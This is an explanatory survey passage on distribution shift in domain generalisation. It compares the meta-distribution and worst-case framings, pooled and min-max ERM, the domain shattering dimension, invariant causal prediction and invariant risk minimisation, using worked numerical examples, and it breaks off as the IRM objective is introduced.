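# Finite-sample and worst-case models of distribution shift in domain generalisation and invariant risk minimisation

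## Training on several environments and being tested on a new one

In domain generalisation, a learner gets labelled data from several sources, such as a few hospitals or wildlife cameras, fits a single predictor, and then has to use it at a new source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) sets out the standard formulation, in which the learner sees no inputs or labels from the new source during training.

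Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it is of little use when the test environment is new. Theorists have mainly tried two other assumptions to connect the training environments with the new one. Under the first, the new environment is another random draw from the process that produced the training environments. Under the second, an adversary picks the new environment after seeing the predictor, usually within stated limits. The choice of assumption can change which predictor is best for the same data.

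### Environments, risk and pooling

An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is one source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. What counts as one source depends on the application. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), it is a motion- or heat-triggered camera fixed at one spot in the American Southwest. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), it is a patient, whose blood sample contains many cells that a pathologist has to sort by type.

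Write P_e for the distribution in environment e, X for an input and Y for its label. A predictor f turns inputs into predicted labels, and a loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The *risk* of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The learner's data come from E *training environments*, and the predictor is tested on a new one, the *test environment*.

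The obvious way to train is to combine the data from all environments and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss on the combined data. This is *pooled ERM* (empirical risk minimisation), and it ignores which environment each example came from.

### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment about cows and camels to illustrate what can go wrong. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Beery and colleagues found a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach, its top five labels included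 "water" and "seashore" and no cow.

The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment. The background is an *environmental feature* because its relation to the label changes between environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, call such features "spurious". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, deliberately avoid that word because the label may itself cause an environmental feature, in which case the correlation is genuine but unstable.

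The problem is hard because the most accurate predictor within any one environment will generally use environmental features. A predictor that ignores the background therefore loses some accuracy wherever the background helps.

Training on several environments gives the learner a way to distinguish correlations that change between environments from those that don't. Suppose grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another (numbers from Arjovsky and colleagues). The correlation between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the correlation between cows and their shape stays the same. Pooling the data hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers routinely do this when they shuffle data from different sources before splitting it into training and test sets.

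### Three objectives

"Works in a new environment" can mean at least two things, and neither is quite what a learner can calculate.

| Objective | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | $\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f)]$ | Q, a probability distribution over environments |
| Maximum risk | $\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{A}} R_e(f)$ | 𝒜, the set of environments that could turn up |
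| Training average | $\min_f \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} R_{e_i}(f)$ | e₁, …, e_E, the environments already observed |

In each row the learner picks f from some fixed class of predictors so as to make the quantity as small as possible. (The double-struck 𝔼 is an expectation, and has nothing to do with the count E.)

Blanchard and colleagues describe sampling in two stages. An environment is drawn from a distribution Q over environments, called the *meta-distribution*, and examples are then drawn from that environment. Training and future environments all come from Q, but the learner has seen only finitely many of them. This is the *finite-sample framing*, where the "sample" is a sample of environments. Its simplest objective is mean risk, the average risk over environments drawn from Q. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out that a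 predictor with an average error of 0.25 can be perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest.

In the *worst-case framing*, a predictor is judged by its maximum risk, which is its risk in whichever environment in 𝒜 is worst for it. This framing assigns no probabilities to environments, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. The maximum risk therefore depends on which environments 𝒜 contains. Arjovsky and colleagues allow even hypothetical ones, such as an environment in which somebody has switched off the Sun. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that nobody can solve the maximum-risk problem from a finite set of training environments without restricting how environments may differ. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) give a simple reason in *Rural Readiness*. If every hospital in the training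 data serves an identical population, and the new clinic serves a markedly different one, the data don't show how to serve the clinic, however many hospitals there are.

Of these quantities, a learner can directly estimate only the training average, using each environment's data to estimate R_e(f). Minimising this estimate is equivalent to pooled ERM when every environment supplies the same number of examples. Otherwise, hospitals with more examples get more weight in the pool. If the training environments are independent draws from Q, the training average approaches the mean risk as E grows, but no comparable argument relates it to the maximum.

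### Two predictors, with numbers

An invented example shows how the objectives can favour different predictors. Predictor A uses the animal's shape and misclassifies 10% of photographs in every environment. Predictor B relies on the background and misclassifies only 2% where the cue holds, but 60% where the cue is reversed and the cows stand on sand.

Let p be the share of environments with the cue reversed. B's mean error is then 2% × (1 − p) + 60% × p. At p = 5% this is 4.9%, less than half of A's 10%, so B is better on average. A is better in the worst case, where its error is still 10% and B's is 60%. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on the use. A company tagging holiday photographs would probably want B, while in some medical uses people would insist on A. The mean errors are equal when p is about 13.8%, and above that A is better both on average and in the worst case.

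Suppose the learner doesn't know p but has ten randomly drawn environments, with enough data in each to know both error rates exactly. If p is 5%, the chance that none of the ten is reversed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. When that happens, B has 2% error in all ten environments. Its average and maximum errors are both lower than A's, so even a very cautious learner would find no reason in these error rates to prefer A.

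If one of the ten training environments is reversed, it shows that B can fail, but pooled ERM still chooses B because B's average training error is 7.8%. Pooled ERM chooses A only if at least two are reversed. This matters more when reversal is common. At p = 20%, B's mean error is 13.6%, so A is better by either standard, but about 38% of random samples of ten environments contain at most one reversed environment, and pooled ERM then chooses B. At p = 5%, a learner would need 59 environments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversed environment.

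### Too few examples, or too few environments

The learner in that example had unlimited data from each environment and still went wrong. A learner can therefore have too little data in two separate ways. With too few examples per environment, it misjudges the risks in its training environments, and with too few environments, it may know those risks exactly but not the risks elsewhere. Dwork, Hu and Shao distinguish ordinary sample complexity, the number of data points needed to learn one environment, from "domain sample complexity", the number of environments the learner must collect data from.

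Both counts appear in a bound by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, for environments drawn from a meta-distribution. They ask how far the mean risk of pooled ERM can exceed that of the best predictor in the class. With m examples in each of E environments, and for typical classes of predictor, their bound on this gap shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mE}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}$$

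As m tends to infinity, the left-hand term goes to zero and the right-hand term does not change. This upper bound alone does not establish whether enough examples could make up for a lack of environments, but the example of A and B shows that in general they cannot.

Experimental results are partly consistent with this. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on cropped animal images from ten camera locations. It erred on 8.14% of images at those locations and on 19.56% at new ones. They then retrained it with a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location, and accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Doubling the data from half to all therefore raised accuracy by only 0.4 of a percentage point. Adding locations didn't help much either, since performance at new locations was stable once there were more than two training locations. They expected the gap between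 training and new locations to narrow only with far more than ten training locations.

Recent robotics studies use more environments. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers recorded people pouring water and arranging a computer mouse in 32 environments, up to 120 times in each, and tested the resulting robot policies in eight new ones. Scores rose with the number of training environments, even when the total number of demonstrations was held constant. Using all the demonstrations from each environment was hardly better than using half. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), extra data seemed to stop helping by two hours per location, while new locations were still helping at 64. In *π0.5* (2025), household robots trained on data from between 3 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct samples each time.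 Their performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations, and at 104 they did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

These are all average scores over a modest number of new places. They are good evidence that environments can be the scarce resource, but we can infer little from them about how a robot would perform in the worst environment it might meet.

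Much of the theory assumes infinitely many examples from each training environment, which isolates the effect of having too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues make this assumption so that any failure comes from the training objective rather than from noise in small samples. Chen and colleagues make it to study what they call *environment complexity*, the number of training environments an algorithm needs before its guarantee holds.

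The assumption of unlimited records from each hospital suits negative results better than positive ones. If a method fails under this assumption, collecting more records at the same hospitals won't fix it. If it succeeds, we still don't know how many records it would need in practice. Li and colleagues keep m finite, which they consider more realistic.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the unlimited-data setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for a linear model that IRM discards the environmental features only if the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of those features, d_e. Chen and colleagues let the spread of the environmental features vary randomly between environments, and gave a different algorithm whose environment complexity grows only with the logarithm of d_e. *An Online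 Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) replaced the single worst test with a long series of them, and proved that, without further assumptions, no method then has a better worst case than pooled ERM or a noisy variant of it.

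## The view that new environments are drawn like the training ones

Someone who has driven for years in California can usually drive in a state they have never visited, even though the roads and climate differ. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* to motivate the finite-sample framing. They grant that nobody can generalise to arbitrary places, since a learner cannot recognise a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like it. The framing relies on the hope that the differences among past environments are representative of the differences to come.

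If environments are drawn independently from the meta-distribution Q, each one acts as a single data point, and much of the ordinary theory of random samples applies.

The learner can also test its finished predictor on environments it set aside. If the predictor is acceptable in all of 59 such environments, the arithmetic from the cow example applies: a predictor that was unacceptable in 5% or more of environments would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The learner doesn't need a theory of how environments differ or how the predictor works to run this test. Held-out environments also give an unbiased estimate of mean risk, as Li and colleagues point out, whereas held-out examples from the training environments give an optimistic one.

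### From blood samples to average error

This view goes back to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted to automate gating, in which an expert draws lines on a series of scatter plots to separate one type of blood cell from the rest. Each patient is a separate environment, but some tendencies hold across patients. For instance, lymphocytes have low side-scatter measurements and high CD45 measurements. Blanchard and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to assume a meta-distribution over patients.

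Their predictor takes two inputs, the cell to classify and the whole unlabelled sample from the same patient, so it can adapt to a new patient without labels. This helps to the extent that the unlabelled cells reveal the right labelling rule, which Blanchard and colleagues take as a working hypothesis in their later, longer paper. The 2011 paper bounds the gap between the average training loss and the average loss on new patients. As in the bound by Li and colleagues, one term is proportional to 1/√E, and extra cells per patient don't reduce it.

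They trained the method on blood samples from ten people and tested it on samples from 25 others. It misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for pooling. With so few people, this difference is too small to show that adapting to the patient helped.

Garg and colleagues keep the meta-distribution but drop the unlabelled sample. They measure error on a random example from a random environment, and show that this reduces the problem to ordinary learning. If the learner keeps only one example from each training environment, those examples are independent draws from the mixture of all environments, and the error on that mixture is the average error across environments. Any class of predictors that is learnable in the ordinary sense is therefore learnable here too, with as many environments as an ordinary problem would need examples.

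Garg and colleagues call this "somewhat dissatisfying", because one would hope that more data per environment would help. They found that it can help with computation. In one of their models, each environment has its own rate of wrong labels. The learner trains a classifier inside each environment, uses it to relabel one held-out example, and then learns from the cleaned examples. This is efficient for many classes, but they knew of no efficient algorithm for when every example has its own error rate. They also tested feature selection on university web pages, where the task was to classify pages as faculty, student, course and so on. Some features predicted the type of page well at one university but not at another. Removing them improved predictions at universities outside the training set.

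### Why pooling is hard to beat on average

If the goal is low mean risk, pooled ERM already minimises an estimate of it. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a heavily revised version of the paper by Li and colleagues, examines how much better any method could do. It compares an upper bound on the excess risk of pooled ERM with a lower bound on the excess risk of the best possible method on the problem that is hardest for that method. Excess risk is mean risk above that of the best predictor in the class.

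They do this in three settings, all with *covariate shift*, where only the frequencies of the inputs change between environments and the probability of each label given the input stays the same. As before, m is the number of examples per environment.

| Further assumption | Excess risk of pooled ERM, up to constants | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/√(mE) + 1/√E | No method has a better rate |
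| Any two environments are within a distance σ | 1/√(mE) + the smaller of σ and 1/√E | Little, whether E is small or large |
| No input is more than ρ times as likely in one environment as in another | ρ/√(mE) + (ρ − 1) × training error | No better rate, if training error is near zero |

The last row has no 1/√E term. If every input can occur in every environment and the hypothesis class contains the true labelling rule, a large enough sample from a single environment is sufficient to learn that rule.

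The proof for the first row combines two extreme kinds of problem. In one, all environments are identical, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with mE examples. In the other, each environment consists of a single example repeated m times, so the learner effectively has only E examples. The hardest problem is at least as hard as either of these, so no method can avoid the 1/√E term in general.

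This conclusion depends little on covariate shift. Allowing more kinds of problem can only raise the lower bound, and the earlier upper bound by Li and colleagues does not require covariate shift. Pooled ERM therefore has the best possible rate for mean risk under any meta-distribution.

This does not prove that pooling is best, for two reasons. First, it concerns rates, and the constants leave some room for improvement. For error rates and a class whose complexity is exactly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, the two bounds in the first row differ by about a factor of ten. Second, it concerns general-purpose methods on their hardest problems. A method based on correct knowledge of how environments differ in a particular application may do much better.

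Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, reach a similar lower bound with unlimited data in every training environment. In their construction, all environments share the same s possible inputs, but each environment assigns labels to those inputs at random, with fixed odds for each input. The best predictor gives every input its more common label. However many examples the learner collects from an environment, it learns only one coin toss per input. Let h be the smallest allowed bias of these coins, so that h = 0.2 permits odds of 60 to 40. For any learning algorithm, there is then a meta-distribution on which the excess average error is at least

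$$c\,\min\left(\frac{s-1}{Eh},\; \sqrt{\frac{s-1}{E}}\right)$$

where c is a constant. The result applies when the class can label the s inputs in every possible way and E is at least its VC dimension. When the coins are nearly fair, the square root is the smaller term, and halving the excess error takes four times as many environments.

The authors use this to explain why specialised methods perform poorly on DomainBed, the benchmark suite that accompanied *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Its seven datasets each have three to six environments. The theorem gives this explanation some support, but it concerns a worst-case meta-distribution whose environments share no labelling rule. It doesn't show how many environments any particular dataset needs, or that a method that correctly assumes some invariant features would need so many.

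Wang and colleagues showed only that more training environments help when the test environment sits at the average of Q, which is the easiest case for pooling. They used ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time and the reliability of the colour varies by environment. They drew the rate at which the colour disagrees with the label uniformly between 0 and 1, and tested at a rate of exactly one half, where colour carries no information. Pooled ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training environments to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, while IRM's rose from 55.0% with four to 72.9% with 192. The average of a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is also one half, so with enough environments colour carries no information in the pooled data either, and the pooled data have the same distribution as the test environment.

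### Asking for most environments instead of the average

A predictor with low average risk can still fail in individual environments, but Li and colleagues show how to turn a bound on the average into one that holds for most environments. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk in a new environment is at most the mean risk plus √((1 − κ)/κ) times the standard deviation of the predictor's risk across environments. For 95% of environments, the multiplier is about 4.4. If the risk is the same everywhere, the standard deviation is zero, and the bound on the mean applies to every environment.

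Dwork, Hu and Shao aim at most environments directly. The user picks an error level τ that counts as acceptable and a share γ of environments in which failure is tolerable. The learner has to find a predictor f such that

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R_e(f) > \tau\big] \le \gamma$$

and has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training environments. (Eastwood and colleagues fix the share and minimise the error level instead, which they call quantile risk.)

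The main assumption is that the class contains one predictor whose error is at most τ − α in every environment that Q can produce, where τ is the highest acceptable error and α is a margin. In the paper's running example, an acceptable error is 0.3, which is better than guessing. Dwork and colleagues think of this predictor as capturing "universal laws", such as the part of a doctor's knowledge that holds for patients anywhere. They assume nothing else about how environments are related.

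This assumption is weaker than assuming invariant features, but it can still fail. If two environments give opposite labels to the same inputs, no predictor has an error below one half in both.

### Counting environments with the domain shattering dimension

The test with 59 held-out environments works for one finished predictor. In training, however, the learner chooses among many candidates by how well they do in the training environments, and some will do well by luck. The number of environments needed to rule this out depends on how freely the predictors' successes and failures can vary from one environment to the next.

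Dwork and colleagues measure this with the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of environments is shattered if, for every split into two groups, some predictor in the class has error below τ − α in every environment of one group and above τ in every environment of the other. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set. It works like the VC dimension, with environments in place of inputs and whether the predictor's error is acceptable in place of the label.

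For a small invented example, take τ = 0.3, α = 0.1, two hospitals and four predictors:

| Predictor | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| f₂ | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| f₃ | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| f₄ | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All four combinations of success and failure occur, so the two hospitals are shattered, and the learner cannot infer from a predictor's success at hospital 1 whether it works at hospital 2. Shattering three hospitals would take eight predictors, so d is 2 here. If every 0.40 were 0.25 instead, the predictors would still differ, but no error would exceed 0.3, so d would be 0 and the learner could pick any of them without seeing a hospital.

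d is also small when the environments are similar. If no predictor's error differs by more than α/2 between any two environments in the family, d is at most 1, however complicated the predictors are.

### Min-max ERM, and how pooling fails

The algorithm that Dwork and colleagues analyse is *min-max ERM*. It estimates every predictor's error in each training environment and picks the predictor whose highest error is lowest:

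$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \max_{i \le E} \; \hat R_{e_i}(f)$$

They use a toy example to show why pooled ERM is inadequate. One hypothesis has an error of 0.3 in every environment. Another has an error of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5, no better than chance, in the rest. Pooled ERM tends to choose the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But if errors up to 0.4 are acceptable, the second hypothesis fails in half of the environments, while the first never fails.

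More training environments make this worse, because pooled ERM becomes more likely to pick the second hypothesis. If each environment has the same amount of data and the estimates are accurate, pooled ERM picks that hypothesis whenever fewer than 60% of the training environments are bad for it. The chance of that is about 62% with ten environments and 97% with a hundred. Min-max ERM picks the second hypothesis only if none of the training environments is bad for it, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten environments.

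The second hypothesis is better on average, so pooled ERM isn't making an estimation error by choosing it. The two goals conflict even when environments come from a meta-distribution and the learner has seen many of them.

In the cow example, with 20% of environments reversed, pooled ERM selects the fragile predictor B in about 38% of samples of ten environments. Min-max ERM selects B in only about 11% of samples, because a single reversed environment rules B out.

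That sensitivity is a drawback when the main assumption fails. Suppose the labels at one training hospital are so noisy that every predictor errs on at least 45% of cases there. Min-max ERM will then select a predictor with much higher errors at all the other hospitals, up to 45%, if it does even slightly better at the noisy one.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let E be the number of training environments, which the paper calls n. If the acceptable predictor exists and the error estimates are accurate enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, min-max ERM returns a predictor whose error exceeds τ in at most a share

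$$\gamma = O\left(\frac{d\,\log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}\right)$$

of environments. The algorithm doesn't use τ or α, so the user need not settle on them before training. A more lenient τ with a correspondingly larger margin can only lower d, and so shrinks the share of failures.

The proof treats each environment as a data point. Each predictor labels an environment 1 if its error there is above τ and 0 if its error is below τ − α, and leaves the environment unlabelled if its error is in between. The VC dimension of these labelling functions is exactly d. Because some predictor is acceptable everywhere, min-max ERM returns a predictor that labels every training environment 0. The remaining step is to show that such a predictor is unlikely to label more than a fraction γ of all environments 1.

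Suppose there were such a predictor, and a second batch of E environments were drawn. The predictor would probably fail in more than γE/2 of them, having failed in none of the first batch. Because both batches come from the same source, this is equivalent to pooling all 2E environments and randomly splitting them into two halves. For any one pattern of failures, the chance that they all land in the second half is at most (1 − γ/4)^E. A lemma by Noga Alon and co-authors limits the number of patterns to roughly (2E) raised to a multiple of d log E. Multiplying the chance by the number of patterns and solving for γ gives the bound. The log² E factor appears because the logarithm of the number of patterns is roughly a multiple of d log² E.

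Dwork and colleagues prove that any algorithm must leave a share of at least order (d + log(1/δ))/E, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the upper bound except for the log² E factor. This lower bound can't hold for every family of environments. If no two environments share any inputs, one predictor may be best in all of them, and the learner could output it without seeing any data, even when d is large.

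They therefore add a few environments to the family. Each shattered environment gets a counterpart, which mixes the same inputs, with their labels flipped, into a large number of easy cases. If a learner has seen neither member of a pair, its data don't determine which one Q contains, and no predictor does well on both. Q puts most of its probability on an uninformative environment, so the learner needs many draws to see even half of the others.

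The lower bound also applies to a stricter error threshold than the upper bound does. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the lower bound applies to thresholds below about 0.22.

The "near-matching" bounds can still be far apart in practice. The theorems do not specify the constants, but if they are all 1, d = 5, and γ and δ are both 5%, the upper bound is about 8,200 environments and the lower bound is about 160. The robotics studies in the previous section, which were large for the field, had around a hundred environments or fewer.

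Nor is d easy to find out. Dwork and colleagues say that it is generally hard to compute, as the VC dimension is. They do give a cap:

$$d = O\big(\text{VC dimension} \times \log(1/\alpha)\big)$$

This cap holds for any family of environments, and some families reach it. So every class learnable from ordinary examples is also learnable in this sense, provided that an acceptable predictor exists. The cap follows from a counting argument. To shatter k environments, a class needs 2ᵏ predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than α in at least one environment. A modest number of representative examples can replace each environment while preserving these differences. The 2ᵏ predictors must then label the combined examples in 2ᵏ different ways, and the VC dimension limits the number of possible labellings, which in turn limits k.

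### Predicting a set of labels

The cap grows without limit as the margin α goes to zero. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) run into a similar problem in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*. They let the predictor return a set of labels, so a diagnostic system can return two diseases when the evidence is consistent with both. For every disease, the predictor must have high enough recall, meaning that the set includes the disease for a large enough share of the patients who have it. An environment counts as a failure if recall is too low for any label, and the goal is again to keep the share of failures low.

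The previous approach required the class to contain a single-label predictor that was acceptable in every environment, which is impossible if the environments disagree too much. Predicting sets of labels avoids this problem. A predictor that always returns every label has perfect recall in every environment, so an acceptable predictor exists as long as the class includes this one. The difficulty is then keeping the sets small, since a system that always lists every disease is useless.

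Tsibulsky and colleagues define a VC dimension over environments much as Dwork and colleagues do, but without a margin. They prove that this dimension is infinite for linear predictors with two or more input variables. So without restrictions on the environments, no number of training environments ensures that training performance reflects performance in new environments for all linear predictors at once.

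They recover a guarantee by assuming that the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution in every environment. The mean can move freely, but the covariance can change only in overall scale. With K labels and D input variables, the number of environments needed is then of the order

$$\frac{K^2\,\big(D + \log(K/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2}$$

With that many training environments, any linear predictor that meets the recall target in all of them will, with probability at least 1 − δ, miss it in at most a fraction γ of new environments. For two labels, ten variables, γ = 10% and δ = 5%, about 5,500 training environments are needed if the constant is 1. The theorem covers only recall and doesn't limit the size of the sets, which the training objective is meant to keep small.

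### The leftover share and the wrong meta-distribution

Suppose a health service uses a predictor with γ = 5% in 1,000 clinics. About 50 of them may have errors above τ, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far above, so the errors there could be close to 100%. The theory also gives no way to tell which clinics these are, and they may have a lot in common. For example, if 4% of clinics are in remote areas, the predictor can fail in all of them and still meet the target.

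The number of independent environments can also be smaller than the number counted. Sixty hospitals may provide little more than six independent draws if they belong to six chains and each chain uses the same equipment and procedures throughout. A problem that affects 5% of chains has a 74% chance of being absent from all six.

The most serious risk is that future environments don't come from Q. Dwork and colleagues were motivated by the problem of bringing medical research from well-funded institutions to communities without access to them. But the hospitals that contribute labelled data are likely to be the well-funded ones, and Dwork and colleagues note that diagnostic tools may be limited in rural regions. The meta-distribution behind the training data would then cover only hospitals that can afford to take part.

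If no group of environments is more than ρ times as common in the future as under Q, the bound on the share of failures rises from γ to ργ. With γ = 5% and ρ = 10, that allows failure in up to half of the new environments. There is no bound for kinds of clinic that have zero probability under Q. Testing on held-out hospitals won't reveal the mismatch, because those hospitals also come from Q.

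## The view that a predictor must withstand the worst environment

The worst-case framing doesn't require a meta-distribution, so nobody has to estimate how common rural clinics will be or judge whether the hospitals that supplied data resemble those that didn't.

One reason to plan for the worst environment is that a correlation can reverse. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) mentions models for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs that relied on where the data came from instead of on the lungs. Suppose most positive scans came from one hospital and most negative scans from another. A model that recognises the first hospital's scanner will look accurate on held-out scans from both. If a third hospital uses the same scanner mainly on healthy patients, the model may do worse than guessing there.

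No predictor can withstand every conceivable change, so this view also requires something to stay fixed, usually the mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes.

### Finding causes by looking for stability

Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from smoking, which is a cause, and coughing, which is a symptom. If a strong cough medicine becomes popular in one region, coughing becomes a worse guide to cancer there, but smoking causes cancer as before. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Trygve Haavelmo was the first to formalise the idea that a model predicting a variable from its direct causes stays correct when someone intervenes on the other variables.

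Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this around and used stability to find the causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps:

1. For every possible set of input variables, test whether the relation between that set and the label is the same in all environments. In the linear version, this means checking that the regression coefficients and the spread of the errors match.
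2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every set kept.

One of their examples uses gene activity in yeast. The first environment consists of ordinary yeast, and the second of strains that each have one gene deleted. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the second environment, so the empty set of inputs fails the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so YPL273W alone passes.

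If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, it contains all the reported variables, which are those common to every passing set. The guarantee assumes that no environment changes the mechanism that generates the label, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes.

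The method may report only some of the causes, or none. With a single environment it reports nothing, because even the empty set passes. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues proved that the environments reveal all the causes if, for example, each variable other than the label is the sole target of an intervention in at least one environment. In simulations with 100 kinds of model, their method reported a false cause at most about 5% of the time, while every rival did so at least 40% of the time for some kinds of model. Their method was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100, and a rival method was best in 54.

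Patel (2026) showed in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, with varied enough environments, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The direct causes are therefore the smallest stable set but usually not the only one, since adding an unrelated variable leaves the set stable. This matters for identifying the causes but less for prediction, because once the direct causes are known, the extra variables add no information about the label.

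To be "varied enough", the environments must expose every set that contains an effect of the label and every set that lacks a cause. Either condition can fail without the other, and the second fails in some ordinary models. For instance, if a change in one cause pushes the label's mechanism to a plateau, changes in the other causes no longer have any influence.

Testing for stability is also difficult with finite data. Patel tried two natural tests that should have wrongly rejected the true causes 5% of the time, but they did so 49% and 100% of the time. The test he adopted wrongly rejected them 6% to 9% of the time. Picking the smallest accepted set recovered exactly the right causes in three of eight runs with 1,000 variables, four of them causes, and a sample size of 2,000. All the data were synthetic.

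### Why unlimited shifts favour the invariant predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂, of a numerical label Y:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

Here N(0, σ²) is a random draw with mean 0 and variance σ². The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. In both, X₂ is Y plus a little noise, so it predicts Y much better than X₁ does.

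Now let an adversary intervene and hold X₂ at some value c. A predictor a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ then has a mean squared error of

$$(1-a_1)^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + a_2^2c^2$$

The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by choosing a large c if a₂ is not zero, or by holding X₁ at a large value if a₁ is not 1. Only the rule "predict X₁" has a bounded error, and it is both the invariant rule and the causal one.

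| Rule | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 10 with X₂ held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM: 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 8,800 |
| Min-max ERM: 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ | 0.93 | 0.95 | about 9,100 |
| Invariant rule: X₁ | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Min-max ERM, which protected against fragile predictors in the previous section, does not help here because it only guards against failures that occur in some training environment, and X₂ works well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under regularity conditions, minimising the highest training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. If using X₂ lowers the risk in every training environment, it also lowers every such average.

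The table also shows that the invariant rule has about 11 and 21 times the error of pooled ERM in the two training environments. If future environments resemble these two, the extra error brings no benefit. However, *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf, 2015) proves that predicting from the invariant variables is optimal against an adversary, and also gives examples where the environments are so diverse that it beats pooling even on average.

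The adversary doesn't actually need unlimited power for the invariant predictor to be optimal. Ahuja and colleagues prove this for squared error under two assumptions. First, given the invariant features, the label has the same mean in every environment and a constant variance, v. Second, in at least one allowed environment, the remaining features add no information about the label. The reasoning goes as follows:

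- The invariant predictor's error is v in every environment, so its maximum is v.
- In the environment where the other features add nothing, no predictor can have an error below v.
- Every predictor's maximum error is therefore at least v, and the invariant predictor attains it.

So it is enough for the adversary to remove the correlation, but the strength of the shifts still determines how much the invariant predictor gains. If the adversary can do no more than that, the gain may be small, whereas in the table above it has no limit.

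Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) give a similar condition in *A Causal Framework for Distribution Generalization*. The causal predictor is optimal in the worst case if at least one allowed intervention removes *confounding*, the influence of hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the label. Christiansen and colleagues also note that when interventions are bounded, other linear predictors can have a lower maximum risk than the causal one.

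Arjovsky and colleagues let even the "unlimited" adversary change the amount of noise in the label Y only within a finite range. The adversary cannot change the average value of Y given its direct causes, since prediction would otherwise be impossible. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new clinic where the disease itself works differently.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction suits inputs like gene activities, each of which could plausibly be a cause. It is a poor fit for photographs because no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow, and the number of sets of pixels to test doubles with every added pixel. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to learn suitable features from data like photographs.

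IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

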